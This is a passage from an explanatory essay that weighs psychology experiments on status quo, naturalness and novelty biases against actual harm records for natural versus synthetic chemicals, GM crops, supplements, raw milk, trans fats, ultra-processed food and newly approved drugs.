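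The fourth question was about the colour of a new car, and the bias mostly disappeared. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most people know which colours they like, changing the order costs nothing, and the outcome is certain. In the story, the current colour had also been the choice for only two days, and the dealer had picked it. Xiao and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they are all consistent with the bias being strongest when people are unsure what they want or what a change would bring. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* suggests that the bias may also depend on how dissimilar the options are, and two cars that differ only in colour are very similar.

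People also favour existing arrangements when real money is involved. Xiao and colleagues recount that Pennsylvania and New Jersey once had different standard car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium, but 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did. Pennsylvanians are unlikely to have valued the right to sue that much more. But some drivers in both states may never have thought about the choice, and keeping the standard policy through inattention isn't evidence that someone thinks it is better.

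In the University of Arkansas paper *Longer is Better?*, Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall describe five experiments on whether age alone makes something seem better. In the first, people compared an existing university degree requirement with a proposed replacement. They rated the existing requirement more highly the longer they were told it had been in force. Fear of losing something in the change might have explained this result, so the second experiment involved no choice. Participants read about acupuncture and rated it more highly when they read that people had practised it for longer.

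That response is sensible if people tend to abandon useless treatments. The researchers knew this, so they turned to things whose age should matter less. People found a painting more pleasing, and an oak tree more beautiful, when they thought it was older. In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half were told it had been on the market for 3 years and half were told 73. The group told 73 years rated it higher. Nobody gave its age as a reason, and most mentioned taste, texture or smell.

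The chocolate experiment is good evidence that people can use age as a cue without noticing, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. A brand that has lasted 73 years has probably pleased many customers, so its age is a fair reason to expect good chocolate. Someone unsure how to rate one small piece might reasonably let that expectation affect the rating a little.

People may favour something just because it exists, even if it isn't old. Overcoming Bias' *Status Quo Institution Bias* quotes four studies in which people rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative, and found a form more attractive when they heard that it was common. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) found this pattern only in people who resist change. People who welcome change rated long-standing or common things less favourably. An average across both groups can therefore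 hide opposite responses, and it will vary with the share of each group in the sample.

*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* reported, based on four studies with 2,454 people, that people prefer technology older than themselves. The first study used aerogel, a real material that few people have heard of. The researchers told each participant that it was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born (Fisher, *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?*, Nautilus, 2022).

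Smiley and Fisher attribute the preference to people treating whatever predates them as a normal part of the world. The aerogel experiment can't quite establish that, because the earlier date also gives the material 30 more years of use. A forty-year-old would be judging a material that had been in use for either 55 or 25 years, and could reasonably trust the older one more. In the other three studies, which covered more than 60 real technologies, people's age when each one was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. An older and a younger person judging the smartphone are judging something with the same record, so its record can't explain why the older person is warier. Their different experience of it might, however, since the older person remembers life before it.

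### The same harm from nature and from people

Most of the experiments described so far measure which of two things people prefer. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) instead measures how bad people find a harm that has already happened. In four experiments, people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more harshly when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical risk information. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute these results to the affect heuristic, which means judging something by the feelings it arouses. People who already feel uneasy about nuclear power would therefore interpret the same figures more negatively.

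Studies of hazards also suggest that people prefer the natural. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found in 1993 that environmental emergencies upset people more when humans had caused them. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* cites evidence that people would rather be injured by lightning than equally injured by a fallen power line. It also notes that most research on this preference has been about products people swallow or apply to their bodies, so work on hazards helps check that the preference extends beyond such products.

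The bird experiment does not show that people misjudge danger. A person can know exactly how many birds died and still think an oil spill is worse when a company caused it, because the company could have prevented it and should be held responsible. Such a spill may also be more likely to happen again. The nuclear comparison is closer to a judgment of risk but has a similar weakness. Someone with good reason to think nuclear power is riskier than solar power shouldn't drop that belief completely after reading one set of figures from a psychologist.

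### Why people have these preferences

The simplest explanation is that people think natural things are safer. Meier and Lappas found that people who thought the natural drug was safer and more effective were more likely to choose it. In *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?*, members of the public rated the natural drug about three quarters of a point safer on a nine-point scale, although they had just read that the risks were the same. But they gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

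A better test is to change the belief and see whether the choice changes. Consumers usually think of natural products as safer but less potent, and prefer them more for preventing illness than for curing it. When researchers described natural products as riskier and more potent, people instead preferred them more for curing illness. Beliefs about safety and potency therefore cause part of the preference.

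Beliefs about safety can't fully explain the preference for natural things. The physicians rated the two drugs as equally safe, and most still chose the natural one. Many people in the 2004 studies kept their preference when the products were chemically identical. Safety can't explain a preference between lightning and a power line either, because the injury is the same. These people seem to value naturalness for its own sake, on moral or aesthetic grounds. *Naturally better?*, a review by Meier, Dillard and Lappas (2019), allows for both causes, since people may believe that natural things are safer and also assume by default that they are better.

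Moral judgments are hard to separate from judgments about harm. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes research in which students were more likely to think it wrong to improve mental performance with an artificial substance than with a herbal one. People in such studies also tend to think the artificial substances are more harmful, so their moral objection may just be a worry about side effects. To test this, an experimenter would have to persuade the students that the two substances are equally harmless and then ask again whether taking each is wrong.

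Another possible cause of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Suppose one job has better pay and another has a shorter commute, and a person with neither job would value these advantages equally. If losses count double, then once this person has either job, switching to the other would feel like losing twice as much as they gain. Loss aversion could explain the students' answers about office rents. It can't explain why people think better of acupuncture when it is older, because nobody in that experiment had anything to lose.

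A second possible cause is that people regret or blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so this bias can look like a preference for the status quo. A parent who would feel worse about a vaccine's side effect than about an infection may refuse the vaccine without thinking that existing arrangements are better. Researchers can tell the two biases apart by making the current arrangement end unless somebody acts. If an office lease will lapse unless the tenant renews it, a tenant who wants to keep the office has to act, while one who only wants to avoid acting will let the lease lapse. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the two biases operate independently, so a study that finds one hasn't necessarily found the other.

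The last explanation is that people are making a reasonable guess about something the experimenter left out. If a safety commission already spends 70% of its budget on cars, somebody presumably had a reason, and a student who knows nothing else about road safety might sensibly defer to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied which split was the current one, so they knew that being current was no evidence of a split's quality, but the students didn't know this. Telling the students that a coin toss had decided the current split would remove the reason to defer, and any remaining preference would be easier to call a bias.

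The same problem affects the drug experiments. Twenty years of studies and a 0.5% rate of serious side effects can't rule out a cancer that takes thirty years to appear. A person might reasonably suspect that plant ingredients people have eaten for centuries are less likely to cause one, even though long use is poor evidence about slow harms. Describing the two drugs as chemically identical is a much better control, because a molecule's effects don't depend on whether it came from a plant or a factory, but people have to believe the description. *The Naturalness Bias*, a 2025 review, suggests that scepticism about science may contribute to the preference. Someone who generally doubts scientists has little reason to accept their assurance that two drugs are the same.

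### What the experiments cannot measure

None of these experiments can show how often the cue is right in ordinary life. If an experiment gives a natural and a synthetic drug exactly the same risks, being synthetic has a likelihood ratio of 1 in that experiment, meaning it is no evidence of higher or lower risk. The ratio may be different for the drugs sold in a pharmacy.

Suppose synthetic drugs were three times as common among harmful drugs as among harmless ones. A patient who had learned this would avoid synthetic drugs, and might keep doing so out of habit when a questionnaire gave both drugs the same risk. If synthetic drugs were instead equally common in both groups, a patient who picked up the same habit from advertising would give the same answer. Both patients would be among the 79%, and we couldn't tell from the questionnaire whose habit was the better guide to risk.

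Training people to ignore the word "natural" would help the second patient but could harm the first, unless it also taught people what to look at instead.

Experiments could better test whether people rely too much on naturalness by showing them many products, some harmful and some harmless. Researchers would first have to know how well naturalness predicts safety, which requires data on actual injuries.

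## Harm records for natural and synthetic products

Scott and Rozin argue that nature did not evolve to help or hurt people, so they see no reason to expect natural products as a group to be safer than synthetic ones. If they are right, being synthetic should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The largest set of counts for checking this comes from cancer tests on rats and mice.

### Natural and synthetic pesticides

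Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Dietary pesticides (99.99% all natural)*, estimated that the average American eats about 1.5 grams a day of natural pesticides, the poisons that plants make to defend themselves. For synthetic residues, they used measurements by the US Food and Drug Administration, which had tested food for 200 chemicals and found 105. The combined intake of those 105 was about 0.09 milligrams a day, so 99.99% of the pesticides in the diet, by weight, were natural. About half of the 1.5 grams came from coffee, but someone who never drank it would still have eaten thousands of times more natural pesticide than synthetic.

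Weight is a poor measure of danger, because poisons differ enormously in strength. The researchers therefore also compared how often each kind of chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals. By 1990, scientists had tested only 52 natural pesticides, and 27 of them did. Gold, Slone and colleagues (2001), in *Pesticide Residues in Food and Cancer Risk*, later gave counts for every chemical in their database with tests in both rats and mice, whether or not it was a pesticide:

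| | Caused cancer | Did not | Share that caused cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chemicals | 271 | 180 | 60% |
| Natural chemicals | 79 | 60 | 57% |
| Synthetic chemicals as a share of the column | 77.4% | 75.0% | |

Synthetic chemicals make up 77.4% of the rodent carcinogens and 75.0% of the non-carcinogens, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Allowing for chance, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.94 to 1.13. Learning that one of these chemicals is synthetic raises the chance that it causes cancer in rodents only from 59% to 60%.

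Gold and colleagues also mention that 37 of 60 agents known to cause cancer in humans occur naturally, but a list of carcinogens alone cannot give a likelihood ratio.

The animals in these tests get the highest dose they can tolerate, which is nearly toxic. Such doses can kill so many cells that the surviving cells keep dividing to replace them, and each division can introduce a mutation. Gold and colleagues think this is why about half of all chemicals fail the test, and why the tiny residues in food probably pose little or no risk. Their argument is reasonable, but it weakens their comparison of natural and synthetic chemicals. If the tests mostly detect injury from huge doses, equal failure rates show only that the two kinds are about equally injurious at those doses, and they could still differ at the doses people eat.

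To take account of dose, Gold and colleagues ranked 87 human exposures by how close each came to the dose that causes cancer in rodents. Synthetic pesticide residues ranked low, below many natural chemicals in ordinary food. But some medicines and past workplace exposures ranked near the top, and many of those chemicals were synthetic. A chemical's rank depended more on how much of it people received than on whether it was natural or synthetic.

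Nobody has compared random samples of natural and synthetic chemicals, and this objection is harder to answer. Natural chemicals make up about 99.9% of the chemicals people ingest but only 23% of those in the database. If researchers tested natural chemicals mainly when they looked suspicious, and synthetic ones more routinely, the 57% would be too high and the true likelihood ratio would be above 1.03. Gold and colleagues reply that most of the chemicals tested did not cause mutations in bacteria, so suspicion can't have been the main reason for testing them. That is true of the database as a whole, but it doesn't show that researchers chose natural and synthetic chemicals in the same way.

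*Ames, pesticides, and cancer revisited* (2002) objects that fruit and vegetables contain substances that protect against cancer as well as ones that cause it, and that humans have been adapting to such mixtures for more than a million years. Gold and colleagues had already answered the point about adaptation, pointing out that hunter-gatherers did not eat most modern crops, such as coffee, potatoes and tomatoes. They added that the body's main defences, such as DNA repair and liver enzymes, work on broad classes of chemical regardless of origin. The 2002 critique is stronger on farm workers, who absorb far more pesticide than shoppers do. It reports that studies of exposed workers consistently find higher rates of cancer, and of birth defects in their children.

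For its 1996 report *Carcinogens and Anticarcinogens in the Human Diet*, a committee of the US National Research Council examined more than 200 carcinogens, 65 of them natural, and found no clear difference in potency between the natural and synthetic ones. The committee thought natural chemicals might be the greater concern, but judged the data on what people eat too poor to settle the matter. It also noted that regulators had already kept most known synthetic carcinogens out of food. The low risk from synthetic residues is therefore partly due to regulation.

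A more recent comparison favours natural products. Burtscher-Schaden, Durstberger and Zaller (2022), in *Toxicological Comparison of Pesticide Active Substances Approved for Conventional vs. Organic Agriculture*, looked up the official hazard warnings for pesticides on sale in the European Union. About nine in ten of the 256 substances that only conventional farmers may use were synthetic, and 140 of the 256 carried a warning about health or the environment. The 134 substances that organic farmers may use were all of natural origin, and only 4 carried such a warning. Being restricted to conventional farming therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 as evidence that a substance carries a warning.

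But the organic list is a selection of mild substances. More than half are microorganisms, and others include vinegar and milk. European regulators had already banned nicotine and rotenone, two highly toxic insecticides from plants. Burtscher-Schaden, who works for the environmental group Friends of the Earth Austria, and the other two researchers checked whether the harmless items explained the gap. When they excluded microorganisms and everything officially classed as basic or low-risk, more than 90% of the remaining 34 organic substances still had no warning.

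They say the gap exists because chemists screen synthetic pesticides for strength, and most of those that reach the market block one vital process in the target organism. Only three of the organic substances are known to work this way, and they account for 7 of the organic list's 11 warnings. Strong pesticides also need much smaller doses. Farmers typically apply synthetic ones in grams per hectare and most natural ones in kilograms, so a count of warnings can't show which does more harm in a field.

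### Genetically modified crops

Genetic modification and conventional breeding are used on the same plants, so we can compare a newer, more artificial method with an older one. One worry about genetic modification is that inserting a gene might disturb a plant's chemistry and raise the level of a poison it already makes, but conventional breeding can do this too. Gold and colleagues describe a celery, bred to resist insects, that gave people who handled it a rash when they went into the sun. It contained 6,200 parts per billion of psoralens, which can cause cancer, compared with 800 in common celery. In the 1980s, Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much of a natural poison.

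*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a National Academies report, looked for signs of harm in national health records. Americans began eating GM soybeans and maize in 1996, while people in Britain ate very little of either. If the crops caused many cancers, American cancer rates should have started rising faster after 1996, and British rates should not have. The committee saw no such change. Nor did it find evidence that GM food had raised American rates of obesity, diabetes or kidney disease. It concluded that there was "no substantiated evidence of a difference in risks to human health" between GM crops on the market and conventional ones.

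Small effects are easy to miss in national trends, although large ones can show up. The American cancer figures also stopped in 2011, only 15 years after the crops arrived, which is too soon to see a cancer that takes decades to develop. The committee acknowledged this delay. It was also concerned that tests before sale could miss a new allergen. It reported that nobody had taken steps towards checking for allergies after sale, although an earlier committee had called for this in 2004.

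Newer work reaches the same conclusion and has some of the same weaknesses. In *Genetically modified foods and human health*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared disease trends across countries with the dates each country first approved GM products, and found no consistent change in cancer or other major diseases after approval. But an approval date is a crude measure of what people ate, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether India grows GM crops. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, another 2026 review, calls direct harm to health negligible, based mainly on animal studies lasting 26 to 90 days.

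*Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 58 such feeding studies. Animals that ate GM maize had slightly heavier livers, and those that ate some kinds of GM rice had heavier kidneys, but none of the studies reported diseased organs. The difference in liver weight was mostly in females, and it was no longer statistically significant in them without two of the studies. Chance would also produce small differences like these, since with 25 measurements for each of three crops, about four would look significant even if GM food had no effect. Monsanto, which sold GM seed, was a major source of the studies, though Chinese universities and health agencies supplied many of the others.

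The evidence for the safety of GM food is therefore good for common diseases and fairly thin for rare allergies and harms that develop slowly. It also covers only crops that passed safety checks. In the 1990s, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a gene from the Brazil nut into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein would cause reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts. The company abandoned the crop, so it does not appear in records of harm to consumers.

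### Herbs, supplements and raw milk

American supplement makers can sell their products without such checks. Geller, Shehab and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements*, used ten years of records from 63 hospitals to estimate that about 23,000 emergency visits (plus or minus roughly 4,400) and about 2,150 hospital admissions each year are attributable to supplements.

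Some of these visits have little to do with herbs. Summarizing the study, Potts reports that vitamins and minerals, many of which are synthetic, caused 31.8% of the visits once unsupervised children were left out. Herbal and similar products, mostly for weight loss or energy, caused 65.9%. Among people over 65, more than a third of the visits were for choking or trouble swallowing a pill.

More than half of American adults take supplements, so 23,000 visits a year is roughly one for every 5,000 adult users. The total was less than 5% of the number reported for medicines, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Weight loss and energy products linked to majority of ER visits*. This does not show that herbs are safer, because many people who take medicines are old or ill, and they accept side effects in return for a treatment that works. A fair comparison would need similar people taking products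 for the same purpose.

Red yeast rice comes close to allowing a direct comparison between a natural product and a drug. People take this fermented rice to lower cholesterol, and it contains monacolin K, the same molecule as the prescription drug lovastatin. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on additional scientific data related to the safety of monacolins* cites one manufacturer's estimate that adverse events were reported for 0.049% of 3.9 million customers. The agency's experts doubted the calculation, with good reason. People who buy a natural remedy may not connect a muscle ache with it, and *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* notes that patients may not tell their doctors about supplements. A second European project, using a similar method, found half the manufacturer's rate. Since the molecule is the same, any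 real difference in safety between the rice and the drug must come from the dose, the other contents or the supervision.

Some harmful supplements contain synthetic drugs that aren't listed on the label, so people who take them to avoid synthetic medicine are taking it unknowingly. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* examines products in which the FDA found undeclared drugs.

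The worst harms from herbal medicines have been slow to appear. In the early 1990s, a clinic near Brussels added Chinese herbs to its slimming pills, and a supplier apparently sent a species of *Aristolochia* instead of the intended plant. More than 100 women developed kidney disease, and many needed dialysis or a transplant. Doctors later removed the failed kidneys and ureters of 39 of these patients as a precaution, and found cancer in 18. The cause was aristolochic acid, which damages DNA. Healers in Europe and Asia had used *Aristolochia* for about two thousand years without noticing the harm, because the cancers appear years after the last dose.

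Raw milk, which does its harm within days, is a good test of the naturalness heuristic because pasteurised milk differs from it only by a brief heating that kills bacteria. Solenne Costard and colleagues (2017) studied American disease outbreaks between 2009 and 2014. Only about 3% of people drank raw milk and fewer ate raw-milk cheese, but these products caused 96% of the illnesses in outbreaks traced to contaminated dairy. The researchers estimated that raw-milk products caused illness at 840 times the rate of pasteurised ones. The absolute risk was still small, at fewer than 1 in 10,000 raw-milk drinkers a year, though outbreak records miss most individual cases. Preferring the less processed product in this case means choosing a much riskier one.

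### Trans fats and persistent pollutants

The heuristic has also been right in important cases, including trans fats. Early in the twentieth century, food companies learned to turn vegetable oil into solid fat by treating it with hydrogen. Stopping the process partway leaves trans fats, which became common in margarine, biscuits and fried food. A 1990 feeding trial by Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan showed that trans fats raise harmful cholesterol and lower the protective kind. In 2006, Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues pooled long-term studies and found that people who got an extra 2% of their calories from trans fats had 23% more heart disease. The World Health Organization has attributed as many as 500,000 deaths a year to these fats.

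For most of the twentieth century, avoiding margarine because it was artificial would have been the right decision, even though people's grandparents had eaten it. The danger came from trans fats, and most margarine now contains very little of them, although it is just as artificial. Cows and sheep also produce trans fats, which in large doses affect cholesterol in much the same way, but milk and beef contain so little that few people eat enough for it to matter.

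Persistent pollutants are a stronger case, because there is a reason to expect synthetic chemicals to be worse. Bacteria and fungi have had a very long time to evolve ways to break down natural molecules, but some industrial molecules resist breakdown. The insecticide DDT built up in fish and birds until eagles and falcons laid eggs with shells too thin for the eggs to hatch. In 1968, industrial chemicals called PCBs leaked into cooking oil in western Japan and poisoned well over a thousand people. When governments agreed in 2001 to restrict the worst persistent organic pollutants, all twelve on their first list were industrial products or by-products.

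Gold and colleagues object that only a few synthetic pesticides persist in this way and that some natural poisons also accumulate. Potatoes, for example, contain fat-soluble nerve poisons that researchers can detect in the blood of everyone who eats them. Gold and colleagues are right that "synthetic" is a poor substitute for measuring persistence. Mercury and lead are natural and never break down, and organic farmers' copper sprays are on the European Union's list of pesticides to replace, partly because copper stays in the soil. Even so, if someone knows nothing else about an organic pollutant, learning that it is synthetic should make them more concerned.

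### Ultra-processed food

Many nutrition researchers now classify food by how much industry has processed it. The Brazilian epidemiologist Carlos Monteiro and colleagues introduced the category of ultra-processed food, which covers soft drinks, packaged snacks, many ready meals and other industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks rarely use. In a November 2025 series in *The Lancet*, they reviewed 104 long-term studies of diet, 92 of which reported a higher risk of at least one chronic disease among people who ate more of these foods. People who eat a lot of ultra-processed food also tend to be poorer and to smoke more, and statistical adjustments never fully account for such differences.

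Trials avoid that problem. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a US government research hospital for four weeks. The participants were offered ultra-processed meals for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. Both diets offered the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kilograms. A 2024 Japanese trial with nine overweight men found a larger difference of about 800 calories.

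Hall's trial matched its diets on the nutrients listed on an ordinary food label, so those nutrients don't seem to explain the result. The match was incomplete, however, because the researchers made up for the low fibre in processed food by dissolving extra fibre in the drinks. The solid food on the ultra-processed diet therefore had many more calories per bite, and people also ate it faster. A home-made dish that was equally soft and high in calories might have had the same effect.

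Later trials point in that direction but don't settle the question. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 British adults eight weeks of each kind of diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 1% of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the other. Hall's next trial varied the ultra-processed food itself. According to interim results Hall presented in 2024, people ate about 1,000 extra calories a day when the food was dense in calories and very tasty, but almost no extra when it was neither.

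One trial suggests that overeating does not fully explain why people gain fat on ultra-processed diets. Jessica Preston and colleagues (2025) fed 43 young men an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for three weeks each. The diets had equal calories, but the men still gained about a kilogram more fat on the ultra-processed one. The effect is surprisingly large for such a short time, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

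The most likely explanation for the weight gain is that processing often makes food soft, dense and easy to overeat. If so, the harm depends on how processing changes the food, and not only on its nutrients. Ultra-processed foods also differ widely in their health records. Kenny Mendoza and colleagues (2024) followed American health workers for decades and found that sugary drinks and processed meats were associated with more heart disease, and ultra-processed breakfast cereals and yoghurts with less. Avoiding ultra-processed food is still a reasonable rule for a shopper in a hurry, because much of what is on sale is easy to overeat. However, the rule would favour home-made fudge over wholegrain breakfast cereal.

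### Better cues than "natural"

Scott and Rozin's claim that natural is neutral fits the rodent tests well. Elsewhere it is true at most on average, because the natural product is more harmful in some cases, such as raw milk, and the synthetic one in others, such as trans fats. Someone who knows the kind of product can usually judge its harm more accurately than by relying on the average, and more accurately still by considering something other than its origin.

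In Gold and colleagues' data, whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria is a better guide to whether it causes cancer in rodents than whether it is synthetic. Of 219 chemicals that caused mutations, 176 caused cancer, compared with 135 of 271 that caused no mutations. Causing mutations therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, compared with 1.03 for being synthetic. The bacterial test takes days and works the same way on plant extracts and factory chemicals.

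According to *Study of the different evaluation areas in the pesticide risk assessment process*, European regulators will not class a chemical pesticide as low-risk if it causes cancer or mutations, disrupts hormones, has a half-life in soil of more than 60 days, or builds up in living things beyond a set limit. These rules apply to both natural and synthetic substances. Regulators using the persistence rule would have identified both DDT and copper as concerns.

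Knowing a substance's properties is little use for judging its harm without knowing the dose. The same pesticide can be a serious danger to the worker who sprays it and a negligible one to the person who eats the apple. Labeling a product "natural" also makes the dose easy to overlook, because the word applies both to the pinch of a herb that a cook uses and to the concentrated extract that a dieter swallows every day.

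Unlike the other cues, testing and regulation change the records as well as predict them. If a government relaxed the rules for synthetic chemicals because those still on sale had a good record, it would remove one of the main reasons for that record. Both natural and synthetic products can escape testing, and those that do lack this protection. American law exempted many ingredients from the safety review for new food additives if people had commonly eaten them before 1958. Food companies relied on that long use to keep selling partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of trans fats, until the FDA stopped presuming the oils were safe in 2015.

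## Harm records for new drugs and treatments

Medicine is a good place to test the novelty heuristic because regulators record when each drug went on sale and publish many of the serious harms discovered later. Modern drugs also go through trials before sale, so untested products distort the comparison less than they do with herbs. The records partly support the heuristic, since newer drugs have more undiscovered harms, but they don't support the idea that new treatments are worse on average.

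### Harms that come to light after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem that led to official action. There were 123 such events: 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval, but for a quarter of the affected drugs it took six years or longer.

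Only three of the drugs left the market, and a warning can make a useful drug safer because doctors learn who should avoid it. The 32% therefore doesn't mean that a third of new drugs do more harm than good.

The rate of events was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs, 1.9 times as high for biologics (drugs made from living cells), and 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on indirect signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The evidence on review speed is mixed. Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times the rate, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half. Perhaps the quickest reviews had the clearest evidence, and the deadline cut some of the harder ones short. But Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found that faster reviews went with more serious adverse reactions among drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, even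 allowing for how widely people used each drug.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to all 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety action on 130 of them (23.2%). AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 1.4% were withdrawn. The lower total of 23.2% is weak evidence that new drugs have become safer, because some had been on sale for only five years. In a fairer comparison, 20.7% of the drugs approved before a law strengthened the FDA's powers had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, but that difference could be due to chance. The finding about biologics is also uncertain, because among the most recent drugs, biologics went longer than others before their first safety action.

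The share of drugs with a safety problem depends heavily on what researchers count. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted only withdrawals. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, also counted new boxed warnings. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, included milder warnings too, as did Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

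| Study | Drugs | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexchin | 528 in Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawals | 4.2% |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 in the US, 1975–1999 | Withdrawals and new boxed warnings | 10.2% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 in the US, 2001–2019 | The same, plus safety communications | 23.2% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 in the US, 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety communications | 32.0% |
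| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | Rare-disease drugs in the US, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label | 69.2% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs in the US, 2011–2020 | Any new warning, communication or withdrawal | 69.2% |

For the rare-disease drugs, the share falls to 14.5% if only boxed warnings and removals from sale count.

These shares can't test the novelty heuristic by themselves because they leave out older drugs. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers both new and older drugs. It examines 172 cases in which European regulators investigated a suspected harm from a drug. The regulators changed the drug's official information in 101 cases and closed the other 71 without action. Drugs no more than five years old made up 16 of the 101 and 5 of the 71, a likelihood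 ratio of about 2.2. With so few young drugs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.9. For drugs more than 15 years old, the ratio was almost exactly 1.

This ratio measures how often a suspicion about a young drug turns out to be justified, which is not quite the same as how often young drugs do harm. But the results of Lasser and colleagues support the same conclusion. They estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and that half of these changes come in the first seven. That is roughly 1.4% a year for the first seven years and 0.6% a year for the next eighteen. In any given year, a serious problem is therefore about two and a half times as likely to be discovered in a new drug as in an older one.

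Trials before approval are too small and short to detect many of these problems. The medical news site MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, the risk could still be up to about 3 in 1,000.

Patients in trials also differ from those who later take the drug. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time acid reflux in adults, but many doctors gave it to babies, and Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of them died.

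Still, trials find most of the important risks. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, followed 38 drugs approved in Japan in 2014. Eight years later, the drugs' safety plans listed 198 important known risks. The manufacturers had known about 155 of these at approval and suspected another 14. Only 29, or about 15%, were entirely new.

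### Waiting seven years

In response to this pattern, the American advocacy group Public Citizen began in 1999 to advise people to avoid most new prescription drugs for five years after approval. It lengthened the wait after the study by Lasser and colleagues, one of whom worked for the group. Public Citizen's *The seven year rule for safer prescribing* tells patients to "wait at least seven years from the date of release" unless the drug is a rare breakthrough with a documented advantage over older ones.

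Public Citizen supports the rule by citing the study's American withdrawals, 15 of 16 of which (94%) came within seven years. That figure probably makes the rule look better than it is, because many of the drugs had been on sale for less than seven years when the study ended and could still be withdrawn later. In Lexchin's Canadian list, 6 of 22 withdrawals came after more than seven years. One of the six was synthetic salmon calcitonin, which left the market after 21 years because of a link with cancer. A seven-year wait would still have protected patients from the other 16 drugs.

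The rule also works only if other people ignore it, because the added evidence comes from their use of the drug. If everyone waited seven years, a drug would reach the end of the wait with no more evidence than its original trials had supplied. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) compared drugs that had been on sale abroad for different lengths of time before reaching the United States, and found that those with more experience abroad caused fewer problems after American approval. A drug's age is therefore a rough substitute for its exposure record. A seven-year-old drug for a rare disease may have a smaller record than a painkiller that millions of people have taken for two years.

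A new drug can have many early users. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that left the market between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of those drugs had been on sale for less than two years. Lasser and colleagues blame heavy marketing for some of this rapid uptake. They advise doctors to avoid a new drug when an older one works about as well, which is narrower advice than waiting a fixed time before using any new drug.

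### New treatments against established ones

Patients lose out by waiting if new treatments are usually better than established ones. A Cochrane review by Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, measured how often they are. Cochrane is an international network that pools medical evidence. The review covered 743 randomized trials with 297,744 patients. Because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, it used only complete series of trials, including any unpublished results.

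The new treatments did slightly better on average than the established ones. On each trial's main outcome, the pooled odds or rate of a bad result was 9% lower with the new treatment (ratio 0.91, 99% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). The death rate was 5% lower (ratio 0.95, interval 0.92 to 0.98). Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and slightly less than half did worse. This pattern had hardly changed in fifty years.

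Someone who always predicted that the older treatment would do better would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right. Newness has a likelihood ratio just below 1 as evidence that a treatment is the worse one in its trial.

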